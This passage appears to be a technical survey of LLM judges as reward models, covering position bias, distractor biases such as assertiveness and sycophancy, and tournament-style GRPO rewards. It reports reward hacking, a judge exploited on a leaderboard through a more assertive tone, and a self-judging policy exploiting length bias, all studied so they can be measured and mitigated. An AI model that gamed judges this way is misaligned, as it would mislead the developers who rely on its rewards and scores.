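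Position bias can be large. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders and without a tie option. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the best judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1. Random guessing would reverse it on 50%. But the 53% rate doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.1 was only guessing, because a judge that decides clear cases well and picks by position in the rest could reach the same rate.

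Allowing ties makes these figures harder to compare. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the same winner in both orders on 50, calls a tie in both orders on 20, calls a tie in only one order on 15, and reverses its choice on 15. The reversal rate is 15%, but the order changed the verdict on 30 pairs. Counting only reversals can therefore make a judge that often calls ties look more consistent than it is.

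The size of the bias also differs between models, so a correction designed for one judge may not suit another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries and classed 908 cases as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased cases, favouring the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

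According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This is common in training, because one policy's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good. The swap rule turns many of these verdicts into ties, which are better than wrong verdicts but give the policy nothing to learn from.

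Training the judge helps. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small judges to state the probability p that the second answer is better. The reward for each verdict was

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if a rater preferred the second answer and 0 if not. If 70% of raters prefer it, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70, so the best strategy is to report the true split. The table shows how often each judge picked the same winner in both orders.

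| Judge | Untrained, probability only | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0% | 80.9% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.6% | 64.0% | 90.1% |

The training data contained every pair in both orders, with the label reversed to match. That alone may explain much of the improvement, whether or not the judge learns probabilities. The ratings came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than people, although on a separate test the trained judges agreed with human experts about as well as GPT-4 did, or better.

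### Distractors

Asking in both orders doesn't correct a judge's bias towards a writing style, because each answer keeps its style in either position. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether such biases affect scores and comparisons equally. They call a feature a distractor if it appeals to the judge but is irrelevant to the criteria in the judge's prompt. Their three distractors were assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

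Their first dataset adapts IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each of the 400 prompts asks a question and adds three formatting instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write or which words to include. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them to add a distractor while still following the instructions. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

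The second dataset, MT-Bench, contains open-ended questions with answers from six older language models. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred. They then instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to add a distractor to the rejected answer, but not to correct any mistakes, and had the judge compare the pair again. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

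| Judge | Ties on equally good answers: scores | Ties on equally good answers: comparisons | Flips on MT-Bench: scores | Flips on MT-Bench: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, distractors flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of verdicts based on scores. The three distractors had almost the same effect, and the large judges did no better than the small ones.

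A further test paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without distractors, the two larger judges usually recognised the better answer, both when scoring and when comparing, especially if the other answer broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, mostly on pairs where that answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy for scores barely changed.

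Tripathi and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit this on a leaderboard. They took the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench and made their answers more assertive. Those models climbed considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

The paper's appendix reports two other faults of relative judgments. On the UltraFeedback dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 7.6%. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced answer's position in the list.

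### Whether a steady score is a good one

Scoring can look more robust than comparison in an experiment that counts flipped verdicts, even when the scores never identified the better answer. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers, measured exactly, would be 5.1 and 5.3. A comparison picks the better answer, but scores rounded to whole points are both 5. If a confident tone then raises the judge's impression of the worse answer by 0.3, to 5.4, the comparison flips to the wrong answer while both scores stay at 5.

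A judge that gave every answer a 5 would tie on all equally good pairs and never flip, so neither column of the table can show that scores are informative. (The tie rates must come from whole or rounded scores, because probability-weighted averages would almost never match exactly.) The test with broken instructions is much better evidence, since a judge could pass it only by giving the better answer a higher score. It shows that a judge that scores answers can detect a missed instruction despite an assertive tone. But a missed instruction is easy to find by reading one answer, and the test doesn't show that scores would also reflect a slightly clearer explanation or a better choice of example.

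The MT-Bench flips are harder to interpret. Tripathi and colleagues don't report a control in which o3-mini reworded the answer without adding a distractor, so some of the 35% may come from close calls that any rewording would have changed. They also don't explain how they handled pairs with equal scores, which have no less-preferred answer to rewrite. Not every flip is a mistake, because MT-Bench has no objective standard for these answers and a reader might reasonably prefer a politer or more confident one. The judges were open models from 2024, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether written reasoning before the verdict would help.

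A tie does less harm in training than a wrong preference, because it only wastes a chance to learn. This favours coarse scores, but GRPO can undo the benefit by turning a one-point lead over a group of tied answers into a large advantage. The distractor only has to change the score occasionally for the policy to learn from it.

Scoring therefore looks safer when quality means meeting requirements that a judge can check in a single answer. These experiments don't settle which format is safer for judging small differences between open-ended answers. ByteDance's reward models predicted human choices better when they read both answers together.

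### IRPM: learning to score from comparisons

A judge can work in a different format from its training data. Scalar reward models learn from comparisons but score one answer at a time. IRPM (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling), which Song and colleagues first released as IRPO, trains judges that write out their reasoning to do the same.

The training data come from HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons in which raters also said how much better the preferred answer was. The researchers kept about 21,000 pairs where raters called it "better" or "much better". Dropping the weaker preferences raised accuracy by about 2 points, probably because raters are less reliable on close pairs.

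For each pair, the judge sees the prompt and only one of the answers. It writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. The researchers sample four evaluations of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, and reward each evaluation according to the average score of the other answer:

preferred answer: +1 if score > rejected answer's mean + margin, otherwise −1

rejected answer: +1 if score < preferred answer's mean − margin, otherwise −1

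The margin is 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". There is also a small penalty for a reply in the wrong format.

Suppose the preferred answer's scores are 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected answer's are 7, 6, 5 and 4. The means are 6.5 and 5.5. With a margin of 0, the preferred answer's 5 earns −1 because it is below the rejected answer's mean, and the rejected answer's 7 earns −1 because it is above the preferred answer's mean. The other six scores earn +1. GRPO then standardises the rewards separately for each answer, so scores that earned +1 have an advantage of 0.58 and those that earned −1 have an advantage of −1.73. The judge becomes less likely to write the critiques that led to the two scores that earned −1. With a margin of 1, the 6 given to each answer would also earn −1.

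If all four evaluations of an answer succeed, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. Training therefore stops widening the gap between the two answers' scores once the gap is large enough.

Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry model, the average of σ(score difference) over all pairings of evaluations. Training collapsed as scores drifted to the ends of the scale. This reward rises slightly whenever the score gap widens, even if the order is already right, and GRPO magnifies that increase, as it did with the sigmoid reward.

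The fairest test of the finished judge compares 32-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same 21,000 pairs. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one number per answer | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Judge that compares two answers | 84.3 | 71.1 |
| IRPM, one score per answer | 79.6 | 74.6 |

IRPM beat the Bradley-Terry model on both tests and nearly matched the comparison judge on average (77.1 against 77.7). The comparison judge led on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and resists misleading style. This suggests that comparisons don't always make a judge easier to distract. Training may have removed much of the weakness that Tripathi and colleagues found in untrained judges.

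Averaging several scores per answer improved IRPM's accuracy considerably. With two evaluations per answer, it reached 84.0 on RM-Bench, almost level with the comparison judge's single verdict. Across four benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 77.2% with one evaluation to 81.4% with eight, close to the 81.8% of the best published comparison judge in the paper. Because a tie earns half a point, breaking every tie correctly would have added at most about 4 points, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs that IRPM had ranked in the wrong order.

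IRPM scores an answer independently of the policy's other answers. But its training compares answers only within a prompt, so nothing in the training reward makes an 8 on a cooking question equal to an 8 on a tax question. The written guide to the scale may help make scores comparable across prompts, though Song and colleagues didn't test this. Under GRPO, any mismatch in overall score level between prompts wouldn't matter, because subtracting the group mean removes it.

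### IRPM as a training reward

Song and colleagues then used several reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the same prompts. Before training, the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was 47.9%. Training with one IRPM score per answer raised it to 54.0%, more than with a comparison judge called RRM or a scalar model called Skywork-Reward, but not more than with a stronger comparison judge, RM-R1. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer raised accuracy to 56.6%, which was higher than with RM-R1, and used about as much computation as the comparison judges.

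The claim that IRPM beats comparison judges in post-training therefore holds for RRM with a single score, but for RM-R1 only at equal compute. Besides format, the judges differ in their training methods, starting models and amount of data. RRM was trained on about 420,000 examples and RM-R1 on 73,000. MMLU-Pro questions have right answers, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better for training a policy to write well.

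The saving in computation is clearer. With eight answers per prompt, IRPM needs eight evaluations, while RRM makes 32 comparisons. In a separate timing test, the IRPM judge took 82 hours to train and the RM-R1 judge took 60, but training the policy took 47 hours with IRPM and 108 with RM-R1. A Bradley-Terry model was faster still, taking 21 hours to train the judge and 38 to train the policy, because it produces a number without writing a critique.

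### PaTaRM and the size of the training reward

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same idea. Its judge also evaluates each answer of a pair several times. An evaluation earns a reward if it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average. Before scoring, the judge writes a short list of criteria for the prompt.

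Jian and colleagues tried a constant reward, which gives 1.3 for any lead, and a graded one, which gives 1.2 for a lead of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger lead. With the constant reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge's performance collapsed late in training. They attribute this to reward hacking: a tiny lead received the same reward as a large one, so the reward didn't encourage the judge to keep the scores well apart, and noise easily obscured the small gaps that remained.

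That can't be a general rule, because IRPM's reward is also constant once an evaluation passes the threshold, and its training was stable even without the larger margin for strong preferences. The two projects differ in their data, criteria and prompts, any of which could matter. Still, their failures suggest that a reward that keeps growing with the gap can push scores to the extremes, while one given for any gap, however small, can leave too little difference between answers. PaTaRM's graded reward and IRPM's margin both require a minimum gap and add nothing for going far beyond it.

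In a controlled test, Jian and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data and from the same starting models as PaTaRM. The 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on RewardBench (86.3% against 84.3%), but PaTaRM was more accurate on RM-Bench (78.7% against 70.3%). The researchers also had each model choose the best of eight answers. When a small Qwen model wrote the answers, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and the Bradley-Terry model's won 14.7%. When GPT-4o mini wrote them, both models' choices won about 59.9%.

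### Scoring against a list of criteria

A score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters and how much. A rubric divides that decision into smaller questions written for the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write these questions from a reference answer, and gives each a weight and one of four categories:

- essential: a fact or safety check without which the answer fails
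- important: reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality
- optional: style or extra depth
- pitfall: a common mistake or omission

For the question about South Africa's president, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to naming Cyril Ramaphosa, 3 to warning that officeholders change and 1 to being brief. If the score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns, GPT-4's longer answer gets 8/9 (0.89) and Flan-T5-XXL's one-name answer gets 1/9 (0.11). A confident tone earns nothing because no criterion covers it. The scores should also vary less between evaluations, since it is easier to agree on whether an answer names Ramaphosa than on whether it deserves a 6 or a 7.

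This lets developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics are also useful when a program can check the answer, because a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning. It cites work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from programmatic checks did better than either alone.

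Weighting the criteria brings back some of the arbitrariness of an overall score, because someone has to decide that naming the president is worth five times as much as being brief. PaTaRM instead has the judge balance the criteria itself, and Jian and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* for evidence that this can work better than explicit weights.

A rubric makes scores more consistent only if it stays the same for all the answers to a prompt. In an example from PaTaRM about cleaning a showerhead, the judge wrote new criteria for each answer. It gave the better answer 8.3 based on usefulness, simplicity and safety, and the worse one 4.8 based on those three criteria plus comprehensiveness. The order was right, but the extra criterion may explain part of the gap. *Rubrics as Rewards* avoids this problem by using one rubric per prompt.

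PaTaRM's test of its rubrics found small differences between fixed and generated criteria. The best accuracy on RewardBench during training was 80.4% with only fixed criteria for each type of task, 81.2% with only generated criteria and 81.4% with both. Generated criteria had a larger advantage on the hardest conversations, where accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 64.7% for fixed criteria. The test had no version without criteria, so it can't show how much rubrics help overall.

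Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, apply rubrics to generated and edited images. Their Thinking Reward Model writes criteria for each case, answers yes or no to each criterion, summarises the results under three headings, including visual quality, and then gives a score. They trained it first on about 48,000 examples with expert-reviewed rubrics and scores, then on about 4,000 comparisons.

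As with IRPM, a Bradley-Terry-style reward in the comparison stage pushed the scores of preferred images towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a reward of 1 for a score that beats the other image's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. On one benchmark of generated images, accuracy rose from 58.9% for the untrained model to 70.1% after the first stage and 71.2% after the second. On another, it rose from 59.4% to 65.8% and then 67.9%. These figures exclude pairs with tied scores, so they overstate the accuracy of any judge that ties often.

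Most of the improvement came from the first stage, where the model learned from rubrics and expert-checked scores together. Neither benchmark result separates their effects, so the expert-checked scores could account for much of the improvement.

The Thinking Reward Model's scores also stayed more spread out during policy training. Bai and colleagues trained one image editor with this model and another with EditScore, a reward model eight times as large without case-specific rubrics. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore. A wider spread should give GRPO clearer differences to learn from, provided that it reflects quality and not noise. In this experiment, the wider spread made little difference to the finished editors, which scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and differed by no more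 than 0.03 points on the English and Chinese versions of another.

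## Rewards from comparing the policy's answers with one another

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group of the policy's answers to the same prompt, so rewards don't have to be comparable across groups. A developer can therefore have a judge model compare the answers in a group with one another instead of scoring each one separately. Each answer's reward is its win rate against the others.

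### From wins to advantages

The simplest version is a round-robin, in which every answer meets every other:

1. The policy writes N answers to a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair and picks a winner.
3. Each answer's reward is its number of wins divided by N − 1, the number of comparisons it took part in. A tie counts as half a win for both answers.
4. GRPO standardises the win rates and updates the policy.

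Suppose the policy writes four answers. The judge prefers A to all the others, B to C, C to D, and D to B.

| Answer | Beats | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | C | 1/3 | −0.58 |
| C | D | 1/3 | −0.58 |
| D | B | 1/3 | −0.58 |

The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The update makes A more likely and the other three less likely. The verdicts on B, C and D form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them, but counting wins gives the three answers the same score.

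If the judge had preferred B to D, the answers would have had a strict order, with win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A strict order of four answers always gives these advantages, whether the answers are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

A wrong verdict can reverse the direction of an update. If the judge wrongly prefers C to B, B's advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.45, and training makes an above-average answer less likely. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on rewards for machine translation, warns that any such inversion misleads the policy, but some inversions do much less harm than others. If the judge wrongly prefers B to A, both answers still become more likely, though in the wrong proportions. Each mistake also has a smaller effect in a larger group. With eight answers in a strict order, a wrong verdict on two neighbours changes their advantages by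 0.44 each, compared with 0.89 in a group of four.

### What a win rate can't show

Each comparison hands out one win, and a round-robin has N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Dividing the total number of wins by N − 1 gives the sum of the win rates, and dividing again by N gives their mean:

mean win rate = (N(N − 1)/2) / (N(N − 1)) = 1/2

When a policy's answers are compared with one another, their average win rate is always one half, however good the policy is, so it can't be used to track progress. With absolute scores, a developer can plot the average reward and see whether it is still rising, although a rise may come from reward hacking. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used their training rewards only to check that the reward calculation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark. Comparing answers with a fixed reference answer avoids this problem, because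 the policy's win rate can then rise.

Comparison picks a winner even when every answer in the group is bad. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a math problem about how many different final scores are possible in a ten-question quiz. The correct number is 27. One answer was 41, a guess with almost no reasoning. Another was 20, based on the assumption that the number of possible scores is always twice the number of questions, as it is after one question (two scores) and after two (four scores). The judge preferred 20, partly because it was closer to 27.

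Looking for a pattern in small cases is a good habit, and the policy may benefit from learning it. But this pattern fails at four questions, where there are nine possible scores instead of eight. An answer closer to 27 doesn't indicate better reasoning either.

### Running fewer comparisons

A round-robin takes 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders, to reduce position bias, doubles these numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, looked for cheaper formats. Their judge reads two answers together and gives each a score. It does this in both orders, and the answer with the higher total wins. They tried four alternatives to the round-robin:

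- **One anchor.** The policy writes one answer with random sampling switched off, and the judge compares every other answer with it. The scores from these comparisons determine the ranking.
- **Swiss system.** In each round, answers with the same number of wins and losses meet. None drops out.
- **Double elimination.** An answer drops out after two losses. The first pairings are random.
- **Seeded knockout.** The anchor comparisons provide a provisional ranking. The top answer then meets the bottom one, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, and each loser drops out.

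With eight answers, the seeded knockout takes seven comparisons for the provisional ranking and seven for the knockout itself, or 28 judge calls if each comparison is run in both orders.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each format on travel planning. The model works as an agent, searching for places, routes and tickets before it writes a plan. The test has 250 requests, and the score is the share of untied comparisons in which judges prefer the model's work to that of a strong commercial model.

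| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

All the formats helped a great deal, but the differences between them are less certain. With one verdict on each of 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points. The seeded knockout and the round-robin nearly tied overall but differed more on particular tasks. The round-robin led by 23.3% to 16.9% on route planning, and the knockout led by 69.9% to 66.3% on finding nearby places. The knockout is probably good enough to replace a round-robin, but this test can't show that its rankings are equally accurate.

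Seeding a knockout matters because an answer's first match decides whether training encourages or discourages it. ArenaRL turns the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and standardises them. With eight answers, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. The four answers that lose in the first round take the bottom four places, so they all get negative advantages, and the four winners all get positive ones. In a random draw, the second-best answer could lose to the best one in the first round, and training would then make it less likely. Seeding prevents this as long as the provisional ranking is roughly right.

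Converting win rates to ranks also has the drawback that tied answers get different advantages. In the four-answer example, B, C and D have equal win rates, but ArenaRL assigns each a different rank, so one of them would get an advantage of 0.45 and another −1.34.

### ArenaRL's case against absolute scores

Zhang and colleagues used comparisons because of a problem they call "discriminative collapse". As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge's absolute scores for them bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Random variation in the scores can then be as large as the differences between answers, and GRPO magnifies both.

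They illustrate this with one request from a training run. They scored each answer in the group once to find the spread between answers, then scored the same answers many more times to see how much each answer's score varied. That variation was about as large as the spread between answers.

The spread of a single round of scores already includes the noise, so the real differences are smaller than the observed spread. If the observed standard deviation were 0.025 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.020, the real differences would have a standard deviation of 0.015. If the observed standard deviation were equal to that of the noise, there would be no real differences.

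One request can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The paper also doesn't report how often the judge changes its verdict when it repeats a comparison, so the measurement doesn't establish that comparisons are less noisy. A developer could reduce the noise by averaging several scores per answer, which improved IRPM's accuracy considerably. A seeded knockout of sixteen answers takes 60 judge calls if each pair appears in both orders, and the same number of calls could score every answer almost four times. ArenaRL's experiments didn't include averaged scores.

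In the main experiments, the researchers compared ArenaRL with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits each policy update using the probability of the whole answer instead of each token. GRPO and GSPO both used absolute scores from the same judge. The tasks were travel planning, writing research reports from web searches, and open-ended writing.

| Training | Travel planning: win rate | Research reports: win rate | Research reports: completed | Writing: average score |
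|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, absolute scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, absolute scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

On travel planning, ArenaRL raised the win rate by 25 points, while GRPO with absolute scores did not raise it. ArenaRL's result is higher than in the test of formats because the policy wrote sixteen answers per prompt instead of eight. With two answers per prompt, the win rate was 20.8%.

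The comparison has a serious confound. ArenaRL's judge was given the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, searches and final answer, while the judge that scored answers for GRPO and GSPO was given only the final answer. The judges in the final test also assessed the whole trajectory, so ArenaRL trained on qualities that counted in the test and that the other methods' judge couldn't assess.

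The results on research reports are especially hard to attribute to comparisons. The win rates cover only completed reports, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 of 100 reports. Most of the others failed because the agent ran out of context. An absolute score can easily penalise a missing report, so scores bunching near the top of the scale don't explain why GRPO completed fewer reports than the model it started from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that absolute scores may favour longer outputs, which would make such failures more common.

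The writing results are probably the fairest of the three. The tasks involve no searches, and the tests score each text separately, so they don't favour a model trained on comparisons. ArenaRL still led GRPO by 6.7 points.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports a win rate of 32.2% on travel planning for Pref-GRPO, a round-robin method whose judge saw only the final answers. That is 16 points above GRPO, so comparing answers probably accounts for well over half of ArenaRL's 25-point lead. The remaining 10 points may come from letting the judge see the trajectory, from the different format or from chance.

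*ArenaFlow* also reports that one training step with eight prompts and sixteen answers to each took 128 judge calls with GRPO, 240 with ArenaRL and 960 with Pref-GRPO. Training took a third longer with ArenaRL than with GRPO, and more than twice as long with Pref-GRPO. The call counts match one call per comparison, so ArenaRL's would be 480 if each order of a pair needed a separate call.

In the method introduced in *ArenaFlow*, the judge picks the winner of each comparison and names the steps that decided the result. If the winning trajectory ends up with a positive advantage, training increases the advantage of those steps, at most doubling it. The agent also keeps a memory of strategies that worked. Together, these changes raised the win rate on travel planning to 55.4%, from 35.9% for a version of ArenaRL that also skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples. Without the extra credit for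 decisive steps, the win rate was 48.6%.

In the original paper, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was both the judge during training and one of the two judges in the final test. The test judges agreed with people on 73.9% of verdicts, which makes it unlikely that the policy had learned only to get favorable verdicts from Qwen3-Max. In a separate run, the researchers started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model that had not been fine-tuned on travel planning. Its score for finding nearby places rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps. This supports the old argument that comparisons are useful when every answer is bad, but the researchers did not run the same training with absolute scores from that starting point.

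### Tournament-GRPO: the same judge and training budget

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports and changed only how the judge's feedback became a reward. They kept the same judge, number of answers, training steps and material shown to the judge, though the number of judge calls varied. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt, and every method used them.

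In the basic version of the method, eight answers enter a knockout with random pairings, which takes seven judge calls. An answer gets one point for each win, so the winner gets 3 and a first-round loser gets 0. Repeating the knockout with new pairings and adding up the points reduces the effect of an unlucky draw. The method then rescales the points to between 0 and 1, and GRPO adds a reward for following the required format and standardises the total.

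The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. The last column gives scores from a judge that was not used in training.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | 600 steps | 1,100 steps | 600 steps, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| A score for each criterion | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| A score for each criterion, standardised separately | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
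| Round-robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

Training on comparisons clearly worked better than training on a single overall score. After 1,100 steps, the model trained on overall scores was back at 32.1, where it started, while every model trained on comparisons scored well above that. This advantage is unlikely to come only from fitting the training judge's preferences, because the models trained on comparisons also did better under the new judge.

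Absolute scores did much better when the researchers standardised each criterion's scores separately, a method called GDPO, which stops a criterion with widely spread scores from dominating the others. GDPO had caught up with the round-robin by step 1,100. The new judge assessed only the models from step 600, before GDPO had caught up, so the later result has no independent check.

The case for knockouts over other comparisons is weaker. Three knockouts gave the best score in the table at 600 steps and one of the worst at 1,100, and adding repeats didn't steadily improve the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training, but they ran each setting only once, so chance could produce the same pattern. Including groups of four with two winners, they tried ten tournament settings. Their headline gain of 4.5 points compares the best of those ten at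 1,100 steps with the single round-robin run. The average of the ten is 51.8, only about 1 point above GDPO and the round-robin.

It is also odd that a few knockouts beat a round-robin, even though the round-robin compares every pair. Position bias might explain some of this. The round-robin used 28 calls, so the judge saw each pair in only one order, but repeated knockouts shuffle the answers each time.

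Tournaments also beat both kinds of GRPO with absolute scores when the policy was smaller or the training judge was different, though the researchers didn't test GDPO or the round-robin in those settings. The gaps were small on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, where tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5 and methods with absolute scores scored 48.2 to 50.6.

The number of judge calls is a poor guide to running time. Training with one knockout took about 60 hours, even though it used fewer calls than overall scoring. The methods with absolute scores took 11 hours on average. Three knockouts took 68 hours and the round-robin took 89. Longer judge prompts and waiting for earlier rounds to finish may account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't give a breakdown of the time.

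### Reasoning Arena: tournaments only where checks give no signal

When a program can check an answer, the check is usually more reliable than a judge. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues use tournaments only for these groups, and use the check alone to reward answers in mixed groups.

The judge compares the written solutions and can call a tie. In one group where every solution was correct, it preferred the one that justified a step that another had left out. The researchers tried a full round-robin and a "live" tournament with fewer comparisons, which starts before the policy has finished the group. In the live tournament, the judge compares each new solution with the best, middle and worst of those already finished. With eight solutions, the second can be compared with only one other, the third with two and the last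 five with three each, which makes 18 comparisons instead of 28.

Win rates from a live tournament would be misleading, because solutions face different opponents. A solution that loses to the current best may be better than one that beats the current worst. The researchers therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Each solution i gets a strength βᵢ, chosen to make

−(log-likelihood of the verdicts) + ½ × (sum of the squared strengths)

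as small as possible. The second term keeps the strengths finite, even for a solution that won every comparison. The strengths are specific to one group, and the method recalculates them for every prompt, so there is no reward model to train.

To address position bias, the researchers randomise the order of each pair instead of judging it in both orders. This halves the number of judgements, but the bias becomes random noise in individual verdicts instead of cancelling within each pair.

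They trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model from Mistral AI. The table shows average scores on six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Check only | 46.3 |
| Absolute judge scores for every group | 47.3 |
| Round-robin for every group | 51.6 |
| Check, with absolute judge scores where it gives no signal | 51.3 |
| Check, with a round-robin where it gives no signal | 53.5 |
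| Check, with a live tournament where it gives no signal | 53.9 |

Adding absolute scores where the check gave no signal raised the average by 5.0 points. Using a round-robin for the same groups added another 2.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from groups that would otherwise have been wasted, whether their answers were scored or compared.

Even the extra 2.2 points may overstate the benefit of comparisons, because the absolute scale had only three values: 1 for a completely correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for an incorrect one. Since the judge also saw the correct final answer, it would probably give 0 to most solutions in an all-wrong group and 1 to most in an all-correct group, which leaves many ties. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

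The method needs a judge for fewer than half of the groups. Across all groups, the round-robin averaged 12.5 comparisons per group and the live tournament averaged 7.7. The policy also wrote about half as many solutions per training step as under the ordinary method, which discards groups without a signal and replaces them with new ones. Steps were 27% to 41% faster, although running the judge, here a model with 685 billion parameters, requires additional hardware.

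Ranking solutions that are all correct carries some risk. Standardising gives the lowest-ranked one a large negative advantage, so training makes a correct solution less likely because the judge found its explanation less complete. The higher test scores suggest that the ranking did more good than harm here. If a judge preferred long or confident solutions, the same updates would push the policy towards writing longer or more confident ones.

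### SERL: the policy as its own judge

A policy can also compare its own answers. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes four answers to each prompt and then judges all six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, and each answer's reward is based on its share of wins.

The model also trains as a judge. A verdict earns 1 if the winner has a higher overall win rate than the loser, −1 if lower and 0 if the two are equal. In the earlier four-answer example, the three verdicts in favour of A would each earn 1. The verdicts comparing B, C and D with one another would earn 0, because those answers have equal win rates.

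Language models tend to prefer longer answers, and a policy that judges itself can exploit this. Ou and colleagues therefore count a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. They also multiply each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a winner that is 10% longer earns 0.91 instead of 1. During training on summarisation, the average output stayed around 600 tokens with these rules and quickly passed 1,000 without them.

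On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. It reached only 54.5% without the reward for judging, and 54.0% when the model saw each pair in just one order. That last model came to favour whichever answer was second. In separate tests, GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original, with win rates of 62.8% on summaries and 61.5% on stories.

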